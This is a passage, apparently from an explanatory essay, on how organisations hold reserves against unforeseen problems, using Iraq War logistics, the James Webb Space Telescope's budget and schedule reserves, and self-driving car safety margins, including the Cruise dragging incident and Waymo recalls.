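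Sorting caused further delays. American depots sent many mixed loads, with goods for several units on one pallet, and the distribution centre in Kuwait had to open and repack them. More than 9,000 pallets piled up there. A RAND study cited by GAO found that a mixed box took 25 to 30 days on average to get from a port in the region to the unit's supply point, compared with 5 to 10 days for a single-unit box. The poor packing made the lead time in the safety-stock formula both longer and less predictable.

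Communications failures made it hard to know what units needed. Supply units on the move could not send electronic requests to the organisations behind them. The 3rd Infantry Division's supply units received only about 2,500 of the more than 10,000 items they requested between August 2002 and September 2003, which division officials blamed on incompatible or disconnected systems. Marines who could not see whether an order was on its way often ordered again, adding cargo to an already overloaded system. Nextgov's *GAO finds Iraq logistics problems* (2003) reported a $1.2 billion gap between the supplies sent to Army forces in the region and those they had recorded as received. Army officials attributed much of the gap to poor communications, so it does not mean that $1.2 billion of goods disappeared.

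### The case for the plan

The Army's senior logisticians defended their record in Stars and Stripes' *Army says supplies were never more than a day behind in Iraq*. Brigadier General Jerome Johnson said no one had waited more than 24 hours past the expected delivery. Brigadier General Jack Stultz said the force never ran out of food or fuel, though some deliveries arrived on a unit's last day of supply. GAO itself thought logistics in the early phases of the war had improved greatly since 1991, according to Route Fifty's *GAO briefs lawmakers on Iraq battlefield logistics troubles* (2003).

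Speed was the plan's main benefit. Government Executive's *Logistics woes plagued Army division during, after Iraq war* (2003) reports that the 3rd Infantry Division covered 400 miles in 21 days. Defenders of the plan could also argue that a longer build-up would have given Iraq's forces more warning and time to prepare. This argument is weaker against adding trucks than against building an iron mountain of stockpiled supplies. American troops had been gathering in the region since the autumn of 2002, so Iraq already knew an invasion was likely, and a few more truck companies would have added little warning.

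Large stocks can also be wasteful. In a 2004 review of military inventories, GAO found that 923,000 of 1.5 million items had received no customer requests between the start of the war in Afghanistan and the early phases of the war in Iraq. Some may still have been worth keeping as insurance against rare failures, but larger stocks of everything would probably have been a poor use of money.

The soldiers' accounts are more worrying than the generals'. The Third Infantry Division's after-action report describes many units as dangerously low on ammunition, fuel and water, especially during a pause in the advance. Another passage, quoted by Government Executive, mentions "extreme anxiety that failure might arrive at any moment". Both accounts can be true, since a unit with one day of food left runs out just as a delivery that is 24 hours late arrives.

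One victory is also weak evidence that the margin was large enough. A plan with a one in five chance of stalling short of Baghdad would still succeed four times out of five. Peltz, Halliday and colleagues (2005) note in *Sustainment of Army Forces in Operation Iraqi Freedom* that nearly everyone judged the invasion a remarkable success, although some thought it had succeeded despite severe logistics problems.

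The division kept moving partly by using up other margins. Crews took parts from damaged vehicles, drove partly working ones, and postponed maintenance. That got them to Baghdad but left more vehicles broken afterwards. In June 2003, 111 of the division's 185 Abrams tanks and 159 of its 237 Bradleys were out of action because of supply shortages.

RAND still concluded that distribution-based logistics was the right approach, but that the Army and its partners had not finished building it. It recommended stocking heavy, fast-moving goods near the troops and flying in small or rarely needed ones. Military supply organisations had saved about $750 million since early 2004 by applying a similar method, according to RAND's *Targeted Use of Theater Inventory to Effectively Sustain Overseas Forces*, but RAND found that many stock levels were still too low.

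### Clausewitz on strategic reserves

The decision to send combat troops first has a respectable precedent in *On War* (1832), by the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. In Book III, chapter 13, he says a reserve serves to prolong and renew the fighting and to deal with unforeseen events. Both purposes make sense in a battle, where a commander may not learn until late where the enemy is strongest. Clausewitz thinks they make less sense for a whole campaign, because large armies move slowly and usually give some sign of where they are going.

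Clausewitz especially criticises holding troops back for use after the main battle. If that battle largely settles the war, and extra troops would improve the chance of winning it, keeping them away makes defeat more likely, and they will probably arrive too late to reverse it. His example is the war against Napoleon in 1806, when Prussia kept 20,000 men in Brandenburg who could not reach the main armies in time, and left another 25,000 further east to mobilise later.

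The argument is sound if one battle is decisive and the extra troops would help to win it. It applies less well to supplies. A division with enough food for a week does not fight better today because it has enough for two, and the extra food takes up trucks. But supplies that can't arrive in time, such as the parts for Qatar that were still in the United States, are as useless as the 20,000 men.

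In Iraq, the capture of Baghdad was also not decisive. Fighting continued on a scale planners had not foreseen, and several of the worst shortages came after the government fell. An army that expects one short, decisive campaign can reasonably use nearly everything it has to win. If that expectation is wrong, the army starts the next phase with worn-out vehicles and depleted stocks.

Clausewitz accepts a strategic reserve for emergencies that a commander has some reason to expect, but he thinks it becomes less useful as its purpose becomes more general. That would rule out most reserves for unlisted problems. The Iraq campaign suggests that such reserves can be useful, at least for transport. Another 400 trucks would have helped the Army cope with the sandstorm, the bad roads and the extra bottled water even if nobody had predicted them. But the trucks, like the portable pumps at nuclear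 plants, would have had to be close enough to use in time.

### Munitions since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American and European planners have worried most about shortages of munitions. The US Army was making roughly 14,000 155-millimetre artillery shells a month when the invasion began. It set a goal of 100,000 a month by late 2025, but in mid-2025 it was making only about 40,000. The Army had plenty of money and political support, but it had not kept enough factories in reserve and could not build new ones quickly.

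Interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, are even slower to replace. During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, American forces fired roughly 100 to 150 interceptors from their THAAD missile-defence system, perhaps a quarter of the stock, according to press estimates. Pentagon budget documents showed only 12 new ones due that fiscal year. At that rate, replacing 100 would take more than eight years.

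No delivery system can make up for a lead time of years, so a country must stock interceptors in advance or keep the capacity to make them quickly. Clausewitz's advice is also hard to follow here. Saving interceptors for a later war may let a missile through today, but firing them freely may leave too few for a larger attack elsewhere, and commanders can't know in advance which will be decisive.

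## Project reserves: the James Webb Space Telescope

Development projects hold their reserves mostly as money and working days, and NASA's James Webb Space Telescope used up both several times. Webb is about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth and observes infrared light. A sunshield the size of a tennis court, which had to unfold in space, keeps its instruments cold. Between 2009 and the launch in 2021, Webb's estimated cost nearly doubled to about $9.7 billion and its launch date slipped by seven and a half years. Reviewers examined the project repeatedly, so the record of where its reserves went is unusually good.

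### Contingency and management reserve

Project managers keep a contingency reserve for listed risks and a management reserve for work nobody foresaw. According to the National Academy of Construction's *Contingency vs. Management Reserves* (2021), the contingency reserve is part of the baseline, the budget and schedule against which the organisation measures performance, and the project manager can spend it when a listed risk occurs.

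The management reserve sits above the baseline, and the project manager needs senior management's approval to use it. Senior managers are supposed to release it only for unknown unknowns that no contract or insurance policy covers, not for ordinary overruns or design improvements.

Planners can calculate contingency from the list. The simplest method is to add up the expected losses, which came to $10 million for the two risks in the opening section. That is enough nine times out of ten, but if the $50 million loss occurs, the project is at least $40 million short. The method works better with a long list of small risks. For large projects, the Academy prefers a Monte Carlo analysis, which simulates the project thousands of times with different random outcomes. Planners then choose a reserve that is enough in, say, 80% of the runs.

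A management reserve cannot be calculated from a list of known risks. The Academy gives a typical range of 5% to 15% for large, long projects, with the amount depending on the organisation's policy and how unfamiliar the work is. The range is a rule of thumb, like the aircraft designer's safety factor of 1.5.

NASA divides its reserves by who holds them, as GAO's *NASA* (2026) explains. A project manager controls the reserves inside a "management agreement" with the agency. NASA's public promise about cost and schedule, the "agency baseline commitment", is larger, and headquarters can hold the difference. If development costs grow by 15% or a major milestone slips by six months, NASA has to replan the project. At 30% cost growth, it needs a new baseline, and Congress has to reauthorise the project.

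### The 70% standard

To decide what budget and schedule to commit to, NASA estimates a joint cost and schedule confidence level. Analysts give each task a range of possible costs and durations, add the listed risks with their probabilities, and simulate the whole project many times. The joint confidence level is the share of runs that finish both on time and within budget. If 8,000 of 10,000 runs finish on time, 7,500 finish within budget, and 7,000 do both, the level is 70%.

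Estimating cost and schedule together makes sense because a late project has to keep paying its staff. In early 2018, for example, Webb cost about $34.7 million a month.

NASA generally budgets development projects at 70% confidence. Even if the simulation is right, three projects in ten will exceed a budget set this way. A higher standard would tie up money that NASA could otherwise use to start new missions. The bigger weakness is that the simulation contains only the tasks and risks that analysts put into it.

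### A budget with its reserves in the wrong years

When NASA formally committed to building Webb in July 2008, senior managers thought it had a 70% chance of launching in June 2014 for nearly $5 billion. After Senator Barbara Mikulski complained, an outside panel investigated. NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) Independent Comprehensive Review Panel (ICRP) Final Report* (2010) concluded that the project had never had any chance of keeping to that schedule or budget. The project office had not made a fresh estimate from the bottom up, and it had left out known "threats", meaning extra work that had come up during development but had no funding.

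Webb's reserves for fiscal years 2009 to 2013 came to $626 million, or about 53% of what the project office planned to spend. But only $63 million was available in 2009, which was 17% of that year's budget. Goddard Space Flight Center, the NASA centre that managed Webb, had a policy of holding at least 25% every year. In each year from 2011 to 2013 the reserve was over 90% of the budget, partly because the budget for those years was unrealistically low.

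When money ran short, managers postponed work until the following year. Postponed work typically cost two to three times as much, because it delayed other tasks that depended on it. The extra cost then consumed the next year's reserve, so managers had to postpone more work. They had worked this way since before 2008, planning enough work each year to use all the available money. The panel thought this acceptable while engineers were still developing the technology and nobody could estimate the total cost, but not after NASA had promised a cost and a launch date.

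Much of the trouble was an unknown known, in that some people at NASA already knew about it. An internal NASA independent estimate was about half a billion dollars higher than the budget the agency approved. The project rated its cost performance "red" in seven of the next nine quarters, which headquarters took to mean that the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, was failing to control its costs. Headquarters officials also complained of a surprise $90 million overrun by the contractor soon after the 2008 commitment, but the project office already knew about the work and had asked the contractor to submit a proposal for it.

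The panel recommended budgeting at 80% confidence, with 25% in reserve every year. It estimated that Webb could launch in September 2015 for about $6.5 billion, provided NASA found roughly $250 million more in each of 2011 and 2012.

### The 2011 baseline and the errors that broke it

NASA agreed with the panel's recommendations and in 2011 set a new baseline of $8.8 billion, with a launch in October 2018. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012) noted that this was almost nine times the cost projected in 1999. NASA kept that launch date until 2017, when parts of the spacecraft took longer to assemble than planned. In February 2018, GAO reported that the project had used all its remaining schedule reserve, the extra time planned for delays.

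That spring NASA appointed a review board under Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive. The board's report, which NASA (2018) published with its response, described several simple mistakes. Technicians had cleaned propulsion valves with a solvent that damaged them, because nobody had checked with the manufacturer. A technician also wired a test incorrectly and put too much voltage through some sensors. The inspector had taken the technician's word that the wiring was right.

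The most expensive mistake may have been not tightening the lock nuts on the sunshield's covers enough. Engineers worried that the fasteners would snag the sunshield's thin membranes, so workers tightened the nuts only until they were flush with the bolts, which stopped them from locking. Staff found loose hardware inside the spacecraft after testing it with loud noise. In the board's simulation, this problem moved the date by which the telescope had a 70% chance of being ready to launch from 1 August 2020 to 7 March 2021.

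The project had also used much of a less visible reserve, its weekends. About 70% of its scheduled work was already planned for six- or seven-day weeks, so managers could not recover much lost time by adding weekend work.

The board recommended a launch in March 2021, 29 months late. It estimated the added cost at about $1 billion by multiplying the delay by Webb's monthly spending. NASA chose 30 March 2021 as the launch date and raised its estimate of the total cost to $9.66 billion.

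### From 80% confidence to 12%

According to the board's simulation, Webb had an 80% chance of being ready by 23 March 2021. The replan included 9.6 months of schedule reserve, nearly double the roughly five months that Goddard's policy required. But GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) found that the project had used about 76% of its available reserve by October 2019, roughly halfway to the new launch date. Replacing two communications components had used about 17 weeks of that reserve. That month, NASA completed a joint confidence analysis that GAO had recommended, and estimated a 12% chance of launching in March 2021.

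The 80% could have been a good estimate despite this drop. If a forecaster's percentages are accurate, 20% of the projects rated at 80% will be late. Of those whose rating later falls to 12%, 88% will be late. So at most 20/88, or about 23%, of the projects rated at 80% can fall that far, and Webb could have been one of them.

Optimism is probably the better explanation, though, because the board admitted that it had left things out, including some risks that could not be modelled effectively. Young (2018) told Congress that the recommended date made no allowance for further errors that might delay the project by several months, or for extra practice at unfolding the sunshield. The project had just suffered several such errors, so it was reasonable to expect more. The 80% is best understood as the chance of success if no more of them occurred.

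NASA delayed the launch again in July 2020, to October 2021, because of technical problems and the COVID-19 pandemic. The new schedule had 86 days of reserve. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) found about 49 of them left in March 2021 and still put the total cost at about $9.7 billion. By then, problems with the European rocket that was to carry Webb made a further delay likely.

Webb launched on 25 December 2021, and its fuel reserve turned out to be larger than necessary. The telescope carried fuel to correct its path after launch and then to hold its orbit for years. The rocket put it on such an accurate path that the corrections needed less fuel than planned. NASA had designed Webb for a five-year mission, but within days of the launch it announced that the remaining fuel should last well over ten years.

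### Which problems were surprises?

Webb's problems differ in how far anyone could have planned for them:

| Problem | Best description | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Known work left out of the 2008 budget | Listed risk | With proper reserves, the budget would have been about $340 million higher |
| Tears in the sunshield, 2021 | Listed risk | About 24 days of reserve, including some lost to the pandemic |
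| Solvent, wiring and loose fasteners | Avoidable errors | Most of the roughly $600 million that human errors cost |
| Failed communications components, 2019 | Listed kind of risk, though perhaps not these parts | About 17 weeks of reserve |
| COVID-19 pandemic | True surprise for the project | Part of a seven-month delay |

Young put the cost of all human errors at $600 million, according to Popular Science's *Blame loose screws and ‘excessive optimism’ for the latest delay*. That equals about 17 months of Webb's spending at the 2018 rate. The pandemic accounts for only a small part of the total delay.

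Kim (2012), in *Characterizing unknown unknowns*, argues that many supposedly unforeseeable problems were identifiable. A risk may be missing from a project's list because the knowledge does not exist, planners have no access to it, or they ignored it. Kim calls a risk a true unknown unknown only if nobody knows about it, and finds none in Hurricane Katrina, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill or the Fukushima accident. To find hidden risks, Kim suggests asking whether people elsewhere know about them, or whether they arise only at certain times, under certain conditions or in combination.

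These questions might have helped Webb. The valves' manufacturer presumably knew which solvents were safe, and the loose fasteners were a side effect of the precaution against snagging. But Kim worked backwards from famous disasters, after investigators had identified the warnings that mattered. Managers have to find those warnings among many false alarms. Kim had not yet tested the method on real projects.

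Looking for errors one at a time also has limits. Suppose that assembling a telescope takes 10,000 steps, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake that nobody catches. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Planners can't know that the mistake will involve a solvent, but they can budget for a mistake of some kind. The usual division of reserves makes this budgeting easy to overlook. The Academy says that contingency should pay for rework caused by poor quality, but planners often calculate contingency from a list of specific risks, which leaves out mistakes by skilled staff unless someone lists them.

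NASA's next large observatory, the Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope, did much better. In 2021, because of the pandemic, NASA raised its estimated cost from $3.9 billion to $4.3 billion and moved its launch date from October 2026 to May 2027 (audit text in NASA Watch, *GAO Report on Roman Space Telescope*). Project reserves then absorbed cost growth at a contractor, L3Harris. Roman launched on 30 August 2026 (Aerospace America, *NASA launches Roman telescope, slated to probe large swaths of cosmos*, 2026), and its reported cost was still $4.3 billion (CBS News, *Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next "great observatory," poised for Sunday launch*, 2026). NASA called this "ahead of schedule and on budget". The launch was earlier than the original date, but the cost was on budget only by the 2021 estimate. Roman also had no sunshield like Webb's to unfold, so its success is only modest evidence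 that NASA managed its reserves well.

### Pricing surprises from past projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, developed reference class forecasting, a method for estimating the cost of surprises without identifying them in advance. It builds on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people planning a task tend to focus on its details and neglect how similar tasks turned out. Planners collect comparable finished projects, work out how far each exceeded its original estimate, and add enough to their own estimate to reach the level of confidence they want.

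Suppose ten similar projects exceeded their budgets by 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 90 and 200%. A planner who wants a reserve that would have covered eight of the ten adds 60%, and so asks for $1.6 billion for a project estimated at $1 billion. The final costs of the earlier projects already include the effects of any bad solvents, strikes or storms, so the planner does not need to know what caused each overrun.

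The size of a reserve based on past overruns depends heavily on which projects are included. GAO's 2026 review covered 18 NASA projects in development, with combined overruns of nearly $4.7 billion, or about $260 million per project. Almost three-quarters of that total came from one project, the Orion crew capsule. Without Orion, the average is about $70 million. A manager who wants a small reserve can argue for excluding Orion as a special case, while a more cautious manager can argue for including it because any project might overrun as badly.

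Webb's cost was also hard to forecast from past projects because few of them resembled it. A forecaster would have had to decide how much to add for a telescope with so many new parts. Past costs should be a much better guide for a project with close precedents, such as an ordinary road. The 2010 panel checked its $6.5 billion estimate against a curve of historical cost growth and a model of project complexity, but the final cost was almost 50% higher. This is not a fair test of reference class forecasting, since the panel mainly adjusted the project's own budget and assumed extra funding in the first two years.

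A total overrun also doesn't show when a project will need the money. In *‘There are also unknown unknowns’*, Zarghami (2025) tries to forecast the timing for management reserves, using "resilience curves" from similar projects that were disrupted. Such a curve shows how far a project's performance fell and how quickly it recovered. As a rough illustration, Webb completed only about half of its scheduled tasks in the nine months up to March 2018. If the tasks were of similar size, it lost about four and a half months of work, which would cost roughly $156 million at $34.7 million a month.

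Zarghami compared the model's results with those of a conventional method and concluded that the model gives a better understanding of unknown unknowns. This comparison alone doesn't show that the resulting reserves would have been large enough. But the focus on recovery is useful, because a manager may be able to shorten the recovery from a problem nobody could have prevented.

### Do reserves get spent because they exist?

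Some managers object that people will spend any reserve they know about. Contractors may work less carefully if they know there is money to cover an overrun, and teams may spend it on improvements. Reserves also take money from other work. The 2010 panel estimated that holding a 25% reserve for a project as large as Webb could take $100 million or more in a peak year, enough to support a small mission.

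The objection is a good reason to control who can spend a reserve, but a weaker reason to keep the reserve small. When Webb's reserve was too small, its managers postponed work and ended up paying two or three times as much for it. People who run out of money and time may also reduce safety margins. The 2018 board worried that staff would take technical risks as a "relief valve" for pressure on cost and schedule, much as Lockheed had thinned the C-5A's wing to meet its weight guarantee.

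Organisations can make it worthwhile to leave a reserve unspent. Bob Prieto, writing for the Academy, describes a project that used released contingency to fund a performance bonus and increase the management reserve, some of which the company eventually kept as profit. Webb's operators also benefited from leftover fuel, which extended the mission. But a bonus for unspent money could tempt staff to hide problems, and on a spacecraft a hidden problem may be impossible to repair after launch.

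### Padding and pooled buffers

People also keep reserves that their managers can't see. Someone who expects a task to take 10 days may promise it in 14 to avoid being blamed for a delay. In *Critical Chain* (1997), the physicist and management writer Eliyahu Goldratt argued that projects waste most of this padding. People with spare time start late or keep polishing. Those who finish early have little reason to report it, so the next task often starts no sooner, while delays still push it back.

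Goldratt proposed removing the padding from individual tasks and putting a smaller, shared buffer at the end of the project. A shared buffer can be smaller because some tasks will finish early while others finish late. Suppose a project has *n* tasks in sequence, each with *s* days of padding, and that *ρ* is the correlation between the delays of any two tasks. If the padding was in proportion to each task's uncertainty, a shared buffer that gives the whole project about the same protection is

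*s* × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Sixteen tasks with four days of padding each add up to 64 days. If their delays are independent, the correlation *ρ* is zero and the project needs only 4 × √16, or 16 days. A depot gets the same saving in the safety-stock formula when each day's demand is independent. If *ρ* is 0.5, the project needs 4 × √136, or about 47 days. Goldratt's rule of thumb was to keep about half of the padding taken out of the tasks. In this example that is 32 days, which is enough only if *ρ* is no higher than 0.2.

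Delays on Webb were probably strongly correlated. Many of the same people worked on successive tasks, often on long shifts and under procedures that the 2018 board found unclear, and the pandemic slowed every task at once. A manager who cut 64 days of padding to 16 on such a project would remove much of its protection, even though the cut would seem to remove only waste.

As a compromise, Webb's managers divided the 86 days of reserve in their last schedule among the remaining activities but could move days between them. The final environmental tests used 10 of their 14 days. Unfolding and repacking the sunshield was allotted 21 days but had used 28 by March 2021, taking the four left over from the tests and three from later work. If each activity's padding had been fixed, the tests might have used those four days too. With one undivided buffer, the sunshield team could have used the 16 days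 set aside for the launch site without anyone deciding that this was acceptable.

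## Automated driving: following distance and unlisted hazards

Webb's managers could take days or weeks to decide how to use their reserves. A driverless car's software may have less than a second, so engineers have to choose its margins before the car goes on the road. For a familiar hazard, such as the car ahead braking, they can calculate the margin with a short formula. It is much harder to decide what the car should do in a situation nobody has described to them.

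In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street during a manoeuvre that its designers intended as a safety measure. In November 2026 California banned driverless cars run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, from the state's freeways after several of them drove into roadworks.

### The minimum following distance

The formula is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from the worst case they consider reasonable. The front car suddenly brakes hard. The car behind keeps accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. To avoid a collision, the gap must be at least

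*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the front car. The rear car's reaction time is *ρ*, its greatest acceleration during that time is *a*, and *b* is the braking it can count on afterwards. *B* is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. (If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.)

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of one second, an acceleration of 3 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one:

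| Term | Meaning | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| *vρ* | Distance the rear car covers before it reacts | 20.0 |
| ½*aρ*² | Extra distance because it may be accelerating | 1.5 |
| (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* | Its braking distance | 66.1 |
| *w*² / 2*B* | The front car's braking distance | −25.0 |
| *d* | Minimum gap | 62.6 |

The result, about 63 metres, is close to the 60 metres that the three-second rule gives at this speed. If the road is wet and the rear car can be relied on to brake at only 3 m/s², the minimum gap rises to about 85 metres.

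A car that keeps this gap usually has room to spare, because the formula combines several pessimistic assumptions. If the rear car is not accelerating and can in fact brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 45 metres. It could then avoid a front car that hit a fallen tree and stopped instantly, even though the formula does not account for such a sudden stop.

The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than *B* and does not reverse. Engineers could set *B* to infinity, which means treating every car ahead as already stopped. In the example, the gap would grow to about 88 metres. With cars five metres long, a lane could carry about 780 cars an hour, down from about 1,060 at the original gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think such defensive driving would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set reasonable values for all these numbers.

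They also accept that no rule can keep a car out of every crash. A car surrounded by others can do nothing if one of them swerves into it, and could rule this out only by staying in the parking lot. They want a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

The formula takes the gap and both speeds as given, so it provides no protection if the sensors miss the car ahead. Mobileye addresses this with at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. If each system misses a dangerous object once in about 32,000 hours, and the misses are independent, both will miss at the same moment about once in a billion hours. As with the generators at Fukushima Daiichi, the calculation depends on the assumption of independence, and heavy rain, for example, may affect both systems.

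Measuring the cars' crash rate by driving them would take too long, though it would be simpler. The Mobileye paper puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving, and suggests that people will expect machines to do a thousand times better. Showing that improvement would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

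### Known and unknown situations in ISO 21448

A proof about following distance is no help with a flooded road or a police officer's hand signals. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car has broken, because its sensors or software are not good enough for the situation. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of research on the standard, it sorts situations by whether developers know about them and whether they lead the car to behave dangerously. These invented examples take the viewpoint of a developer who has not yet thought of the bottom row:

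| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Low sun hides a traffic light | A traffic light turns red |
| Unknown | A polished tanker reflects an empty road | A carnival float passes in the next lane |

Developers begin by defining the conditions in which the car will operate, as *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes. They test it in known hazardous situations, then look for new ones, for instance with long road trials or randomly varied simulations. If the car mishandles a polished tanker, for example, that situation becomes a known hazard. Developers then improve the car, or restrict where it drives, until the situation is no longer hazardous. After judging the remaining risk, they can put the car into service, but they have to keep looking for new problems and repeat these steps for each.

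The aim is to shrink the unknown hazardous group, but *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of each group is the number of situations in it, not the risk they pose. Ten common or deadly situations can pose more risk than a thousand rare and harmless ones. Developers therefore have to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown situations is low enough. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating this risk.

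Testing works well if most unlisted hazards are of a few kinds. Suppose a car meets an unlisted hazard once every 1,000 miles. If there are ten equally common kinds, each appears once every 10,000 miles, and a million miles of testing will reveal all of them many times over. If there are 10,000 equally common kinds, each appears once every 10 million miles. The same testing will reveal about 950 of them, and fixing those 950 will reduce the rate of unlisted hazards by less than 10%.

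*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that real traffic may resemble the second case. Finding enough of the unknown hazards before deployment might then cost more than any company can afford, even if a car handles every known hazard well.

### Estimating how often something new will happen

Test drivers can at least estimate how often they will meet something new. Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 unusual encounters and engineers sort them by kind. They find 120 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next encounter is of a new kind at

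kinds seen exactly once / total encounters = 120 / 10,000 = 1.2%

The reason is that 120 of the 10,000 encounters in the log are of a kind that appears only once. An encounter picked at random from the log therefore has a 1.2% chance of being of a kind not found among the other 9,999, and the next encounter should be much like one picked at random.

This partly solves the problem of reserving capacity for unlisted problems, because engineers can estimate the probability of meeting one without saying what it is. If a fleet logs 100 unusual encounters a day, its managers should expect about one new kind a day and can hire enough people to deal with it.

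Engineers cannot tell from the estimate how dangerous the new kinds will be. It would be 1.2% whether every new kind were an oddly painted van or every one led to a crash. They could count only the dangerous kinds, but there may be too few for a useful estimate. If none of the 120 was dangerous, the estimate for dangerous new kinds is zero. But if 3 encounters in 10,000 were dangerous, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in a log of this length. At 100 encounters a day, that rate would mean a dangerous surprise about every 33 days.

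The method also fails if conditions change, because the next encounter is then no longer like one drawn from the log. For example, a log from city streets does not represent freeway driving well. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, note that a system's operating conditions can shift over time and produce situations its designers never considered. A software update can have a similar effect by changing which situations the car handles poorly.

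Whether a hazard counts as new also depends on how engineers categorise hazards. If they put all roadworks in one category, a closure marked out in an unfamiliar way will not count as new, even if the car cannot recognise it.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossed a street in central San Francisco against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the lane of a Cruise robotaxi and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), then stopped with her underneath.

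Cruise (2024) later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her by braking the moment she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the robotaxi's driving. He points out that it accelerated while the pedestrian was still crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. The software also tracked both her and the Nissan without accounting for a possible collision between them.

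Her injuries almost certainly became much worse after the robotaxi stopped. The software had lost her exact position and classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, after which the car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the spot. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

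With the correct classification, the car would have made an emergency stop instead. The cause was a wrong location rather than a failure to recognise a person, since after an impact the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. The car stopped because one of its wheels was slipping against the woman, which the software handled as a loss of driving ability. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

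Pulling over was one of the car's fallback states, which it could enter when it couldn't continue normally. Cruise ranked malfunctions in five levels by how well the car could still drive. The car finished its shift at the mildest level, pulled over to a safe place at the middle level, and braked to a halt in its lane at the most serious. Engineers call the final stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term only describes a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, so something else might have been safer.

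Unlike a fuse, a car in traffic has no state that is always safe. If a camera fails, pulling over is a good response because stopping in a live lane may cause a crash, but pulling over is terrible if someone is under the wheels. To choose between pulling over and stopping in place, the software needs an accurate picture of the car's surroundings, and its picture is especially likely to be wrong after a collision.

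Even without foreseeing the Nissan, Cruise could have realised that a car that has just hit something might have a person underneath it. Its staff called it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a crash, and the exact sequence was indeed very unusual. But Cruise could have programmed its cars to stay still after any such impact until a human had looked at the cameras. Koopman recommends a brief wait of this kind. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then.

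The dragging was also an unknown known within Cruise. Remote staff apparently saw it almost at once, but the company's crisis team didn't work it out until 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before Cruise met regulators later that day. In those meetings, Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging aloud. They played or tried to play a full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that the representatives meant to mislead anyone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

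Before the crash, Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, so their record provided almost no information about how they would behave after hitting one.

### Waymo's safety record and recalls

In November 2025, Waymo claimed 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). A year later, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

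Such comparisons depend on finding human driving on similar roads, and the company made these itself. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) checked part of the record and found that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but that crashes per million miles are falling.

The cars seem to do well when a familiar hazard appears suddenly. In January 2026 a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. By Waymo's account, its car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries.

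The recalls involve slower, more confusing situations. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had driven past school buses stopped with their lights flashing, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis because of flooded roads. On faster roads, the cars could detect standing water and slow down but still drive into it, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). A flooded creek in San Antonio swept away an empty robotaxi on 20 April. Another had to be rescued from high water in the same city 16 days earlier, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

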